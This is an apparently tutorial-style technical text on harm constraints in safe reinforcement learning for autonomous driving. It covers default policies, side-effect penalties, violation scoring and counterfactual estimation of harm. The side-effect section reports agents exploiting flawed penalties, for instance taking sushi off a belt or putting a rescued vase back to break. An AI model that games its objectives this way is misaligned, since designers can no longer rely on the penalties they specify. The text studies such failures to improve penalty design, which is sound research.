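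Braking distance grows with the square of the speed, while swerving distance grows in proportion to it. With these figures, the two are equal at 10 metres per second, and swerving needs less room at higher speeds. In *Universally Safe Swerve Manoeuvres for Autonomous Driving*, De Iaco, Smith and Czarnecki (2020) use the point model as a lower bound on swerving distance, because a real car must turn before it can move sideways. They also use a more realistic model with a lower sideways acceleration limit of 2 metres per second squared. With that model, they find that allowing swerves shortens the safe following distance at speeds above 8.1 metres per second if cars brake at 2 metres per second squared, and above 14.6 metres per second if they brake at 4.

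The table shows the harm for four responses to the obstacle, measured as the extra impact speed compared with each of three defaults.

| What the car does | Impact speed (m/s) | Harm if the default is to carry on | Harm if the default is to brake | Harm if the default is to swerve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swerves at once | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Brakes at once | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Brakes after half a second | 14.1 | 0 | 4.1 | 14.1 |
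| Carries on | 20 | 0 | 10 | 20 |

If the default policy is to carry on, the constraint permits every response, including doing nothing. If the default is to brake, the constraint rules out braking late but still permits a collision that the car could have avoided completely by swerving. That collision violates the constraint only if the default is to swerve.

However, swerving is a poor default at shorter distances. If the obstacle is 15 metres away, the car moves only 1.1 metres sideways before reaching it and still hits it at 20 metres per second, whereas braking would reduce the impact speed to 15.8 metres per second. With swerving as the default, an agent that did nothing would therefore be assigned no harm. A better default would swerve only if the car could not stop in time but had enough room and an empty lane, and would otherwise brake.

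Even this default can be too demanding. If the obstacle is 21 metres ahead, the default swerve just clears it. An agent that steers slightly less sharply, at 3.5 metres per second squared, needs 21.4 metres and clips the obstacle at full speed, causing a harm of 20, the same as if it had not reacted. If the agent's controls or sensors cannot match the default, the constraint may be impossible to meet and the multiplier can again grow without limit. For the same reason, the default should choose its actions using only what the agent could have observed. A default that always swerves to whichever side later turns out to be clear holds the agent responsible for harm it could not have foreseen.

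The default also has to suit every safety requirement, because Vaskov and colleagues use a single default for all of them. Suppose a second constraint forbids leaving the lane. A braking default stays in its lane, so an agent that swerves around the obstacle incurs harm under the lane constraint, and avoiding the crash does not reduce that harm. The combined policy also leaves the lane in this situation, so using it as the default removes the problem.

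### Baselines in research on side effects

Researchers in AI safety met a similar problem when they tried to penalise side effects, which are changes that a task does not require, such as breaking a vase while crossing a room. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) subtract from the reward a penalty proportional to d(sₜ; s′ₜ), the deviation of the actual state sₜ from a baseline state s′ₜ. Their measure of deviation, relative reachability, is the average loss in the agent's ability to reach other states:

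d(sₜ; s′ₜ) = (1/|S|) Σ max{0, R(s′ₜ; s) − R(sₜ; s)}

The sum runs over all |S| states. R(x; s) is 1 if the agent is already at s. In the discounted version, it falls towards 0 as the number of steps from x to s grows. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) measures attainable utility instead. Its penalty is the total change, up or down, in how well the agent could perform on a set of other tasks.

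Either measure needs a baseline, but the obvious choice, the starting state, can lead the agent to prevent changes it did not cause. Krakovna and colleagues tested this baseline in a small simulated restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry customer. The agent could reach its goal equally quickly with or without touching the dish, but both measures led it to take the sushi off the belt, because the customer would otherwise eat it and make the starting state unreachable. A vehicle trained this way would have an incentive to interfere with traffic unrelated to its task. A harm constraint avoids this by simulating the default policy under the same noise, so that events the agent does not affect occur in both the actual and counterfactual trajectories.

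Another possible baseline is what would have happened if the agent had done nothing throughout the episode. This also solves the sushi problem, but it can give the agent a reason to undo its own good work. In another test, the agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. The vase breaks in the baseline, so the agent is penalized at every step while the vase is intact. With most versions of the penalty, the agent collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt.

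A harm constraint creates no such incentive, because it ignores outcomes better than the default's. It can do this because its violation function specifies which outcomes are bad, information that relative reachability lacks. The discounted version of relative reachability also ignores gains, but it still led the agent to put the vase back. This is because states with a broken vase take longer to reach once the vase is safe, and the measure counts this as a loss.

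Turner and colleagues therefore proposed comparing each action with doing nothing at that step only. The agent is penalized for each effect once, when it causes it, and gains nothing by reversing it later. This baseline passed both the sushi and vase tests. But Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) show in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* that it also removes the incentive to undo damage. In their example, an agent opens the front door to go to the shop, and the wind will knock over a vase if the door is left open. The agent is penalized for the predicted breakage when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door again. Once it is outside, the broken vase is part of the baseline, so the agent has no reason to go back and close the door. They recommend running the baseline from the start of the episode.

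The same problem can arise in driving. Suppose the car first sees the obstacle from 60 metres away, carries on for 1.5 seconds, and then brakes fully with 30 metres left. It hits the obstacle at 10 metres per second. The car has done no harm compared with a default that starts braking at 30 metres, but a default that starts braking at 60 metres would stop with 20 metres to spare, so the harm compared with that default is 10. Vaskov and colleagues compare the learned policy's whole future with the default's from every state the agent visits, and use the largest discounted harm. The comparison at 60 metres therefore still counts after the car has passed that point, and the agent can avoid the penalty by braking in time.

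Of the ideas in this research, the do-nothing baseline transfers worst to driving. Krakovna and colleagues noted in 2018 that doing nothing at any moment on a winding road leads to a crash, so an agent with this baseline would receive no penalty for spilling coffee in the car. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, call the design of safe baselines for continuous control an open problem. The later *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) builds on attainable utility and adjusts the weight of the penalty, but takes the baseline action as given.

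The two fields also use baselines for different purposes. Krakovna and colleagues wrote in 2020 that their baseline represents what happens by default and need not be safe, because its purpose is to filter out events that the agent did not cause. A default policy for driving has to filter out such events and also set a standard of care.

### Who should set the default

A standard of care depends on a person's duties, as in the example of the shop assistant and the golf clubs. Richens and colleagues give a medical example in which a patient dies untreated. Withholding treatment has a positive expected harm for a doctor whose guidelines required treatment, but zero harm for a bystander with no duty of care, though the bystander may still deserve blame.

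Similarly, the choice between braking and swerving as the default determines whether a manufacturer is answerable for a car that brakes promptly but never swerves. The manufacturer has an incentive to choose braking, the weaker standard, because it makes the same car look safer. In the table, the harm from braking at once falls from 10 to 0 when the default changes from swerving to braking. This incentive is a good reason for a regulator or standards body to set the default, or at least for the developer to publish it before training.

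Existing driving rules may need changes before they can serve as the default policy. De Iaco and colleagues build on Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a framework that specifies how hard a responsible vehicle must brake and how much distance it must keep. They set the required braking at a comfortable 2 metres per second squared, which is adequate if the car keeps its distance. But if the default policy braked at that rate for the obstacle 30 metres ahead, the car would hit it at 16.7 metres per second, and this would excuse the driver who braked half a second late. A default based on an attentive human driver would also require a careful choice of reaction time and braking force.

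### Signs of a badly chosen default

A default policy is probably too weak if learned policies often avoid crashing from starting states where the default crashes. Vaskov and colleagues measure how often this happens and expect adding evasive steering to the tractor-trailer's default to make this less common. Another sign of a weak default is a harm score close to zero at the start of training, before the agent has learned to drive well.

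If the default is too capable, harm stops falling before it reaches zero, even when the agent imitates the default as closely as it can, and the multiplier keeps rising. Vaskov and colleagues encountered part of this problem with the tractor-trailer when they penalised the probability of harm rather than its size, so that a tiny shortfall counted as much as a serious one. Zero harm could require exactly the maximum braking, but their policy sampled actions around an average and rarely hit the maximum.

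A designer can find some faults in a proposed default before any training by running it and plain full braking from the same states and looking for cases in which the car hits harder under the proposed default, as it does when it swerves at 15 metres. Scoring a few crashes against two or three reasonable defaults is also useful. If the harm changes from 0 to 10 between defaults, as it does for the car that brakes at once, the result depends on a judgement about the driver's duties, and the designer should report both figures.

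## Writing the safety constraint

After choosing a default policy, the designer has to write "cause no more harm than the default" as a formula. The formula needs a score for how badly a state breaks the safety requirement, a way to combine an episode's scores into one number, and a comparison between the learned policy's number and the default's.

### Scoring a violation

The simplest violation function g is a signed distance. Vaskov and colleagues used their rover's signed distance from the edge of the corridor, so g is −3 when the rover is 3 metres inside the edge and 0.2 when it is 0.2 metres beyond it.

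A signed distance does not depend on speed, so a truck that overlaps a wall by 10 centimetres scores the same at walking pace as at motorway speed. For the tractor-trailer, Vaskov and colleagues therefore multiply the distance by 1 + v²/2, where v is the vehicle's speed, whenever it overlaps an obstacle. The factor is 3 at 2 metres per second and 51 at 10. They explain the v²/2 term by assuming that the tractor absorbs half its kinetic energy on impact, although v²/2 is the whole kinetic energy per kilogram. The discrepancy affects the weight given to speed relative to overlap, but not which states are violations.

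The speed factor can determine whether the agent did harm. Suppose the default policy ends up 0.3 metres into an obstacle at 2 metres per second, and the learned policy ends up 0.1 metres into it at 6 metres per second. By distance alone, the learned policy did better. With the speed factor, the default policy scores 0.3 × 3 = 0.9 and the learned policy scores 0.1 × 19 = 1.9, so the learned policy did harm.

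A violation function can also become positive before the collision. *Viability of Future Actions* (Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues, 2025) points out that penalising states from which failure is already certain allows smaller penalties and makes the problem numerically better behaved. For a truck approaching a wall, one such function is the stopping distance minus the remaining gap. The truck that starts 6 metres away and needs 10 metres to stop scores 4 immediately. The score stays at 4 while the truck brakes fully and rises whenever it brakes less. At the wall the gap is zero, so the score is v²/10, which is proportional to the energy of the impact.

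Traffic rules are harder to score. Engineers often write them in signal temporal logic, a formal language that combines measurements such as speed with operators such as "always" and "eventually". Each formula has a number called its robustness, which is positive when a trajectory satisfies the rule with a margin and negative when it breaks the rule. For "always stay below 50 km/h", the robustness is the limit minus the car's highest speed, so a car that peaks at 57 km/h has a robustness of −7. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (Halder, Kiltz et al., 2026) reverses the sign of the robustness and replaces any negative result with zero, which gives this car a violation of 7.

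*ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026) collects 19 driving rules and defines a score for each. The score for hitting a pedestrian is the kinetic energy the car loses plus the energy the pedestrian gains. The score for speeding is the square of the largest excess over the speed limit. The score for leaving the road is the area of the car that is over the edge plus the squared distance back to the road, which is included because the area stops growing once the whole car is off the road.

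The rules' ranking matched people's preferences in about 81% of the pairs of trajectories that people had compared. The ranking also depended on the details of the wording. It changed in 69 comparisons when only the car's centre, instead of the whole car, had to stay on the correct side of the road.

One disagreement arose when several pedestrians walked close to the car. The rules favoured evasive manoeuvres to restore the required clearance, but most people preferred the car to hold its course because the pedestrians had caused the violation. Chang and colleagues suggest distinguishing violations the car initiates from those others initiate. A harm constraint makes this distinction if the default policy also holds its course, since the pedestrians would then come just as close in the counterfactual.

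Rules can also conflict, as when a swerve that avoids a crash breaks the rule on lane keeping. Halder and colleagues sort each rule's violations into a few bands of severity and combine the bands, in order of priority, into one number. For example, if the number's decimal digits stand for collision, lack of progress and lane departure, passing a broken-down car by briefly leaving the lane scores 011, waiting behind it scores 050, and hitting it scores 140. A harm constraint on the combined number would not penalise a swerve that prevents a collision. The bands also remove trivial differences, such as exceeding the speed limit by 1 km/h when the default exceeds it by 0.5.

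### From single states to whole episodes

An episode produces a series of scores, and the constraint has to combine them. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) reviews seven common forms. The main choices are to limit the sum of the violations, the worst violation, or the probability of any violation. The table applies each choice to two short drives, with speeds in km/h relative to the speed limit.

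| Speed relative to the limit at five steps | Sum of all scores | Sum of violations only | Worst violation | Any violation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +2, +2, +2, +2, +2 | 10 | 10 | 2 | Yes |
| −10, −10, +8, −10, −10 | −32 | 8 | 8 | Yes |

Adding up the raw scores is dangerous, because slow driving more than cancels the speeding in the second drive. A sum should therefore count only the violations, so that it reflects both how long they last and how large they are. The first drive is worse by this sum, whereas the second is worse by the maximum. Chang and colleagues tried both the sum and the maximum for the clearance between vehicles, and only six preferences changed.

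Vaskov and colleagues use a maximum in their constraints, which also work with a sum. The maximum suits collisions because one bad moment is enough to cause one. Its weakness is that discounting makes distant violations look small. *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that this effect grows with the horizon, and that in some discounted methods the threshold between safe and unsafe states no longer has an exact meaning.

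A limit on the probability of a violation is the easiest constraint to explain to the public, but it ignores how severe the violation is. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) requires every state in an episode to be safe with probability at least 1 − δ. Such limits are hard to optimise directly, so researchers often limit the expected number of unsafe steps instead. The probability of any violation cannot exceed that number, so keeping the number below δ also keeps the probability below δ, but this can be far too strict. If a robot fails in 1% of episodes and each failure lasts 20 steps, the expected number of unsafe steps is 0.2. To bring it down to 0.01, the robot would have to fail twenty times less often, although it already meets a 1% limit on the probability of failure.

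### Matching the default on average

Let M(π) be the largest discounted value of g in an episode under the learned policy, and M(µ) the same quantity under the default. Lower scores are better. The weakest of the three constraints in *Do No Harm* is

E[M(π)] ≤ E[max{0, M(µ)}]

where the averages run over starting states and noise. An ordinary constraint would have zero on the right. Here the limit rises with the violations that the default could not avoid.

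Taking the maximum with zero, called clipping, sets the default's score to zero in every episode that the default completes safely. Without clipping, a default that stops 8 metres short of a wall would contribute −8 to the limit. A learned policy that stops 2 metres short would count as 6 metres worse, even though neither vehicle hits the wall.

The trouble with this constraint is the averaging. Suppose episodes begin equally often from two starting states, A and B, and ignore discounting.

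| Starting state | Default's score | Learned policy's score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 2 | −2 |
| B | 0 | 2 | +2 |
| Average | 2 | 2 | 0 |

From B, the learned policy causes a violation that the default would have avoided, but it still satisfies the constraint because its improvement at A offsets that violation. Limiting the average over only the worst episodes, a common way to control risk, would not solve the problem, because improvements in some of those episodes can still offset violations in others. In their work on multiplier networks, Zhang and colleagues also criticise constraints that average over starting states, and they enforce theirs from every possible starting state.

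### Comparing averages at each state

The next constraint makes the comparison separately at each state the agent visits. It uses the treatment effect, the difference between the average outcomes of the two policies:

C(s) = E[M(π) | s] − max{0, E[M(µ) | s]}

Both averages now start from the same state s and are taken only over the noise. In the example, C is 2 − 4 = −2 at A and 2 − 0 = 2 at B, so the policy fails at B. Vaskov and colleagues call this the clipped conditional average treatment effect. It takes little compute because a neural network can learn the default's average score in advance, which avoids replaying the default during training.

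Because of the clip, the learned policy again doesn't have to match the default's spare margin. But the clip now comes after the averaging, so a policy can fail even if its violations are no worse than the default's on any road. Suppose the default scores −6 on a dry road, where it stops 6 metres short, and 4 on an icy one, and the two are equally likely. Its average is −1, which the clip raises to 0. A learned policy that just manages to stop on the dry road, scoring 0, and also scores 4 on the icy one averages 2 and fails. Clipping each score before averaging would have set the limit at 2.

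C can be negative because the expression as a whole is not clipped. Averaging it over A and B would give zero, which brings back the original problem. Vaskov and colleagues instead limit E[max γᵗ C(sₜ)], which takes the largest discounted value in each episode before averaging. As with the ordinary constraint, discounting keeps this maximum from falling below zero in an endless episode, so a good episode cannot offset a bad one. Discounting also raises the default's dry-road score from −6 to zero, which removes the odd consequence of clipping late. Both problems can reappear in episodes that end.

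The treatment effect still averages over the noise, so it can miss harm that depends on road conditions. Suppose dry and icy roads are equally likely from one state, and again ignore discounting.

| Road | Default's score | Learned policy's score | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Icy | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The treatment effect is 2 − 2 = 0, so the policy passes. But it has replaced crashes on icy roads with equally bad crashes on dry ones, where the default would have been safe.

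### Comparing outcomes under the same noise

The harm constraint compares the two policies on the same road. At state s,

H(s) = E[max{0, M(π) − max{0, M̃(µ)}}]

where M̃(µ) is the default's expected score under the noise inferred from what actually happened. The requirement is E[max γᵗ H(sₜ)] = 0. It is an equality because harm cannot be negative. In the road example, H is (4 + 0)/2 = 2, so the policy fails.

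The formula has two clips, which the following cases separate.

| Default's score | Learned policy's score | Plain difference | After the inner clip | Harm, after the outer clip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −8 | −2 | 6 | −2 | 0 |
| −1 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 2 | −2 | −2 | 0 |

The inner clip prevents the loss of a safety margin from counting as harm. In the first row, the learned policy only passes closer to the obstacle, so the harm is zero. In the second, the harm is the violation of 3 and doesn't include the extra metre of margin that the default had. The outer clip sets the harm to zero when the learned policy does better than the default. This clip is applied before averaging, so an improvement on one road cannot cancel harm on another.

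The original formula from Richens and colleagues has only the outer clip and would count the lost margin as harm if utility rewarded distance. Vaskov and colleagues also extend the comparison to the whole future, because a vehicle may take many steps to leave the viability kernel.

The two formulas also differ when the record does not fully determine the noise. Richens and colleagues compare the actual outcome with each possible default outcome and then average the results, whereas Vaskov and colleagues average the default's score before comparing. Suppose the learned policy scores 3 and the default would have scored either 0 or 6, with equal probability. Richens and colleagues' formula gives a harm of 1.5, while Vaskov and colleagues' constraint gives 3 − 3 = 0. Averaging first can therefore hide some harm. The two methods agree when the noise is known exactly, as it was in Vaskov and colleagues'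 simulations.

A designer can also replace the size of the harm with an indicator, which is 1 if there is any harm and 0 otherwise. The constraint then requires the probability of harm to be zero, much like a limit of zero on Li and colleagues' harm rate. This is equivalent in theory to requiring zero expected harm, because expected harm is zero only if the probability of harm is zero, but training goes differently under the two constraints, as it did with the tractor-trailer.

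### Why the default always passes

A policy that copies the default satisfies the harm constraint from every state. Under the same noise, it follows the same trajectory and gets the same score. If that score is positive, the difference is zero. If it is negative, the inner clip raises the default's score to zero, so the difference is negative and the outer clip sets the harm to zero. The constraint therefore has at least one solution even if every episode starts with an unavoidable crash.

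This argument depends on replaying the same noise. If the simulator instead drew a new road at random for each comparison, the default's expected score in the road example would be 2 every time. A perfect copy of the default would score 4 on an icy road, for an apparent harm of 2. The average harm would be 1, and training could not remove it.

The constraint is also no more lenient than it has to be, because it allows a violation only where the default would also have led to one. Where the default would avoid every violation, its clipped score is zero, so the harm is the learned policy's entire violation and the ordinary rule against any violation applies.

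However, harm cannot be less than zero, so the default and every other solution satisfy the constraint with no margin. Slater's condition, which the proof of a zero duality gap requires, therefore still fails. Allowing a small average harm, such as 0.01, would restore the margin. With a limit of exactly zero, the usual update can never lower the multiplier, so small errors in estimating harm can accumulate.

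A policy can have zero harm and still break the safety constraint from every starting state where the default would break it. This was the case for about half of the rover's random starting states and 22% of the tractor-trailer's. A designer who also wants an absolute limit, such as a crash in at most 1% of episodes, must add it separately, and no policy can meet that limit if a crash is unavoidable from more than 1% of starts.

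Some recent methods handle hopeless states, where no policy can avoid every violation, without specifying a default. *Safe Score Matching* (2026) and *FAITH* (2026) both minimise the worst violation in these states and maximise reward subject to safety everywhere else. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (2026) uses the same measure for vehicles, which is the smallest worst violation that any policy could achieve from a given state. In effect, these methods use the best possible policy as the default, so a crash cannot be excused on the grounds that a weak default would also have crashed. However, the agent must learn which states are hopeless, and a mistake near the boundary makes it optimise the wrong objective. In hopeless states, it also gives up any amount of reward for a slightly milder violation.

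### Learning a constraint from an expert

All of these constraints assume that somebody can write down g. When nobody can, an expert's behaviour may reveal it. If a courier always takes the fastest permitted route and drives around a park every day, the shorter path through the park is presumably forbidden. *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) turns this inference into a training method called Counterfactual KKT (CF-KKT).

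The method first fits a model of the system's dynamics to recordings of the expert. It then takes a 24-step stretch of a recording, randomly alters the expert's actions to make 64 versions, and runs each through the model from the same starting state. The return of each version is its reward over the stretch plus an estimate of the reward still to come. If an altered version has a higher return than the expert's own actions in the same model, CF-KKT treats it as forbidden and trains a neural network, ĉ, to give its states a positive average score.

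The inference assumes that the expert's trajectory is the best of all permitted trajectories. If an altered stretch earned more and every step in it was permitted, following it with the best permitted continuation would give a permitted trajectory that beats the expert's, contradicting the assumption. So any altered stretch that earns more must contain at least one forbidden step. If the assumption fails, for example because the courier avoids the park only out of habit, the method will wrongly mark the park as off limits. The proof also requires an exact model of the dynamics and an exact value for the best permitted continuation.

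Zhang and colleagues checked the inference against the true constraints in five simulated robot tasks. Between 92% and 100% of the selected stretches contained at least one forbidden state. Of the states in those stretches, 75% to 100% were forbidden. This share matters because the training loss raises the average score of the whole stretch.

Counterfactuals alone made the learned constraint far too strict. In all five tasks, ĉ rejected every transition in a test set of imperfect behaviour, and robots trained with it earned essentially no reward in two tasks and little in the other three. CF-KKT therefore adds the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, which describe the best solution to a constrained problem. Roughly, if the expert passes up a small nearby gain in reward, a constraint must be blocking it. The KKT terms also keep the expert's own states permitted. Used alone, the KKT terms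 usually made the constraint too lenient. In a task that limits the speed of a four-legged robot, only 77% of the test transitions were permitted, but the constraint learned from the KKT terms alone accepted 99%. The full method accepted 68%.

In four simulated mazes, Zhang and colleagues measured the overlap between the learned and true forbidden regions as a share of the area covered by either. CF-KKT averaged 0.71, compared with 0.43 for ICSDICE, the main earlier method that learns from fixed recordings. In the five robot tasks, policies trained with CF-KKT's constraints spent 35% to 97% fewer steps in violation than policies trained with ICSDICE's constraints. The largest reduction, in the speed-limited task, was from 87.5 to 2.8 steps per thousand. Reward improved in two tasks and fell in the other three.

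CF-KKT learned these constraints from safe recordings only, while ICSDICE also used 200,000 transitions from imperfect policies that might have broken the rules. But Zhang and colleagues trained the final robot policies for both methods on the imperfect recordings, so CF-KKT avoided possibly unsafe data only when learning the constraints. CF-KKT also depends on knowing the expert's reward function. When they replaced it with a learned approximation, violations in one task rose from 15 to 89 steps per thousand, or to 67 if they also trained the approximation to match the reward's gradients.

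A learned ĉ could serve as the violation function in a harm constraint, but its positive scores would not measure severity. Training pushes the score of forbidden behaviour above a fixed margin and provides no information about which violations are worse. The indicator version of the constraint is therefore a better match, because it counts only whether the learned policy entered the forbidden region when the default would not have. If ĉ marks a harmless area as forbidden, the agent may lose some reward by avoiding it, but if ĉ misses a real hazard, the agent can enter it with a measured harm of zero.

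## Estimating what would have happened

A harm constraint requires the score the default policy would have had in an episode that the learned policy drove. Nobody observes this score, so developers have to estimate it, and the precision depends on how much they know about the environment. If they have a simulator, they can replay the same random events under the default policy. A developer who knows only the transition probabilities has to assume a causal model, and crash rates alone give no more than a range.

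### Replaying recorded noise in a simulator

A simulator draws its own random numbers, so a developer can save them and reuse them in a twin network. *Estimating Categorical Counterfactuals via Deep Twin Networks* (2021) describes how to build one by duplicating the causal model, so that one copy represents what happened and the other what would have happened. Shared exogenous noise links the copies, but their actions differ. For a truck, the first copy holds the learned policy's run, and the second applies the default's actions on the same road.

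A twin network also works when the noise is hidden, but the developer then has to infer the noise from the record instead of reading it directly. That inference is NP-hard, as *Efficient Computation of Counterfactual Bounds* (2023) points out, so no known algorithm does it quickly for every large model.

Vaskov and colleagues had access to all the noise in their simulations. They ran the default policy from each state the agent visited, using the recorded noise, for five steps (2.5 seconds) with the rover and four steps with the tractor-trailer. Beyond those steps, they used a neural network trained to estimate the default policy's average score from each state.

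They blend the replay and the network's averages with a weight, here written m, between 0 and 1. The calculation works backwards through the replayed states:

V̂(s) = max{g(s), γ[m·V̂(s′) + (1 − m)·V(s′)]}

The state s′ follows s in the replay, V is the network's average and V̂ is the blended estimate. Suppose the road is icy and the default crashes on the third step of the replay, with a score of 4. The network's input doesn't include the ice, so it predicts a score of 1 after the first step, 2 after the second and 4 only after the crash. Ignoring discounting, the estimate at the start is 1 if m = 0, 2 if m = 0.5 and 3.5 if m = 0.9. With m = 0, the two policies share their noise for only one step, so the comparison is close to a treatment effect.

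Vaskov and colleagues liken this weight to the stability parameter that Lucas and Kemp (2015) introduced in *An improved probabilistic account of counterfactual reasoning* to model how people reason counterfactually. With probability equal to the stability, a background condition carries over unchanged into the imagined world; otherwise the model draws it afresh. If dry and icy roads are equally likely and stability is 0.8, an icy road stays icy with probability 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. A standard twin network has a stability of 1, so all background conditions stay the same. Lucas and Kemp's more flexible model fitted people's judgments better, but that is a poor reason to lower stability in a harm constraint, because the constraint would then compare some crashes on icy roads with drives on dry ones.

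The developer also has to decide what counts as the same noise in a different state. In the tractor-trailer simulation, random disturbances grow with speed, so a replay should keep the underlying random draw and rescale it to the default's speed instead of copying the disturbance.

Some mistakes are easy to catch. If the simulator draws all its random numbers from one stream, an extra draw on the default's path shifts every later number, and the two runs no longer share their noise. Replaying the learned policy's own actions should reproduce the log exactly, and a policy that copies the default should show zero harm. Neither test detects an inaccurate simulator. If the simulated brakes are stronger than the real truck's, the default will stop in the replay where the real truck could not, and the agent will receive a penalty for an unavoidable crash. Longer replays depend less on the network's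 averages, but Vaskov and colleagues warn that they could take a long time when the simulator is slow.

### Choosing a causal model for known probabilities

Now suppose the developer has no simulator and knows only how likely each outcome is under each policy.

| Outcome | Severity | Probability under the learned policy | Probability under the default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0 | 50% | 70% |
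| Scrape | 1 | 30% | 20% |
| Crash | 4 | 20% | 10% |

After the learned policy crashes, we can use the method in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (Oberst and Sontag, 2019) to estimate what the default policy would have done instead. The method assumes that each outcome j has its own random number gⱼ and that the outcome with the largest log pⱼ + gⱼ occurs. Each gⱼ equals −log(−log u), where u is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. With this distribution, called the standard Gumbel, each outcome j occurs with probability pⱼ.

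The counterfactual comes from rejection sampling, which Kazemi and Paoletti (2022), in *Causal Temporal Reasoning for Markov Decision Processes*, apply at each step of a decision process:

1. Draw a random number for each outcome, say 0.2 for clear, 0.1 for scrape and 1.5 for crash.
2. Add the logarithms of the learned policy's probabilities, which gives −0.49, −1.10 and −0.11. Crash has the largest value, which matches what happened, so keep the draw. Otherwise, discard it.
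3. Keep the same random numbers but use the default's probabilities. The values become −0.16, −1.51 and −0.80, so the default would have stayed clear.
4. Repeat many times and count the results.

About 80% of draws fail at step 2, because the learned policy crashes in only 20% of them. In the remaining draws, the default also crashes in 50%, scrapes in 3% and stays clear in 47%. The default's average severity is about 2, so the harm is 4 − 2 = 2.

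Oberst and Sontag chose this model because it has a property they call counterfactual stability, which is unrelated to Lucas and Kemp's parameter. Switching policies can change the outcome from i to j only if it multiplies the probability of j by more than that of i. In the example, switching to the default multiplies the probability of a clear drive by 1.4, a scrape by 0.67 and a crash by 0.5. A clear drive would therefore have stayed clear under the default, and a scrape could have become a clear drive but not a crash.

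Other causal models also fit the table. In one, a single random number between 0 and 1 determines the outcome, and each outcome covers a stretch of that range as long as its probability. With the outcomes in the order crash, scrape, clear, the learned policy crashes if the number is below 0.2, while the default crashes if it is below 0.1 and scrapes if it is between 0.1 and 0.3. Under the default, the observed crash would then have been equally likely to be a crash or a scrape, though these probabilities depend on the order of the outcomes.

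| Causal model | Default crashes | Default scrapes | Default stays clear | Harm from this crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gumbel-max | 50% | 3% | 47% | 2.0 |
| Single number, order crash, scrape, clear | 50% | 50% | 0% | 1.5 |
| Single number, order scrape, crash, clear | 0% | 0% | 100% | 4.0 |
| Separate, independent draws for each policy | 10% | 20% | 70% | 3.4 |

All four models reproduce the original probabilities exactly, so test driving cannot show which is right. Oberst and Sontag make the same point with a four-outcome example, in which swapping two outcomes in the order changes the counterfactual outcome from one to the other. Counterfactual stability does not identify the right model either, since the second model in the table also satisfies it. For braking, that model is arguably more natural than Gumbel-max, because braking harder tends to turn a crash into a milder collision.

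Even with the right causal model, the probabilities can mislead if they come from records that omit something important. Oberst and Sontag simulated 1,000 patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, under a treatment policy that had access to all the relevant information. They then hid the patients' glucose levels and diabetes status, fitted a decision process to the remaining data, and used that process to train a new policy. The new policy looked better than the original in counterfactual estimates but was actually much worse.

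The individual cases revealed the mistake. In about 10% of them, the patient had died but the model predicted probable survival under the new policy. One such patient had dangerously low glucose. The new policy would have stopped treatment, and all five sampled counterfactuals ended in discharge. A driving log could mislead in the same way if it left out ice that the drivers could see. If they braked hard mainly on ice, the data would make hard braking look dangerous. A braking default would then get a poor score, and the constraint would not count crashes that the learned policy had caused as harm.

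The Gumbel-max method also infers the noise separately at each step. If a road stays slippery for a whole episode, the state therefore has to include friction. Otherwise, evidence from a skid at one step will not carry over to the next.

Long episodes cause another problem. *Counterfactual Influence in Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemi, Lally and colleagues, 2024) proves that a Gumbel-max counterfactual becomes an ordinary forecast once the actual and counterfactual situations have no possible next state in common. This can happen within a few steps if a vehicle brakes early, because it soon travels much more slowly than the one in the log. The log then gives no information about the default's outcome, and the harm calculation becomes a treatment effect. A model with friction as its noise avoids this, because friction matters at every speed.

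As a remedy, Kazemi and colleagues allow only counterfactual actions that keep some overlap with the record, either at every step or at least once in a set number of steps. In a small example, requiring overlap at every step left only the observed path and one alternative. The remedy suits a search for better treatments, but in a harm constraint, the default's actions can't be chosen to fit the record. A developer could still use the overlap test to decide how many steps of a counterfactual to trust.

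### Bounds from crash rates alone

If we assume a causal model, we get a single answer, but we can also calculate the range of answers that the data allow. Balke and Pearl (1994), in *Counterfactual Probabilities*, developed a general procedure for calculating this range and applied it to product liability cases, among others. For two policies that each either crash or don't, a small table is enough to calculate the range.

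Suppose each policy crashes in 10% of episodes, and let x be the share of episodes in which both would crash.

| | Default crashes | Default is safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned policy crashes | x | 10% − x | 10% |
| Learned policy is safe | 10% − x | 80% + x | 90% |
| Total | 10% | 90% | 100% |

Suppose the learned and default policies each crash in 10% of episodes, and x is the share of episodes in which both crash. The learned policy does harm in the episodes where it crashes and the default would not, which make up 10% − x of the total. This share is zero if both policies crash in the same episodes, 9% if their crashes are independent and 10% if they never coincide. The treatment effect is zero in every case because the two crash rates are equal.

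The Gumbel-max model gives the lowest estimate of harm in this range. Oberst and Sontag prove that, with two outcomes, counterfactual stability means that a policy with no higher crash rate than the default never causes a crash that the default would have avoided. Their model therefore gives zero harm for two policies with equal crash rates, even if one actually causes crashes that the other would have avoided.

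If the learned policy crashes with probability p and the default with probability q, the harm rate lies between max(0, p − q) and min(p, 1 − q). With p = 10% and q = 4%, at least 6% of episodes involve harm. With p = 5% and q = 10%, the harm rate could be as high as 5%, even though the learned policy crashes less often than the default.

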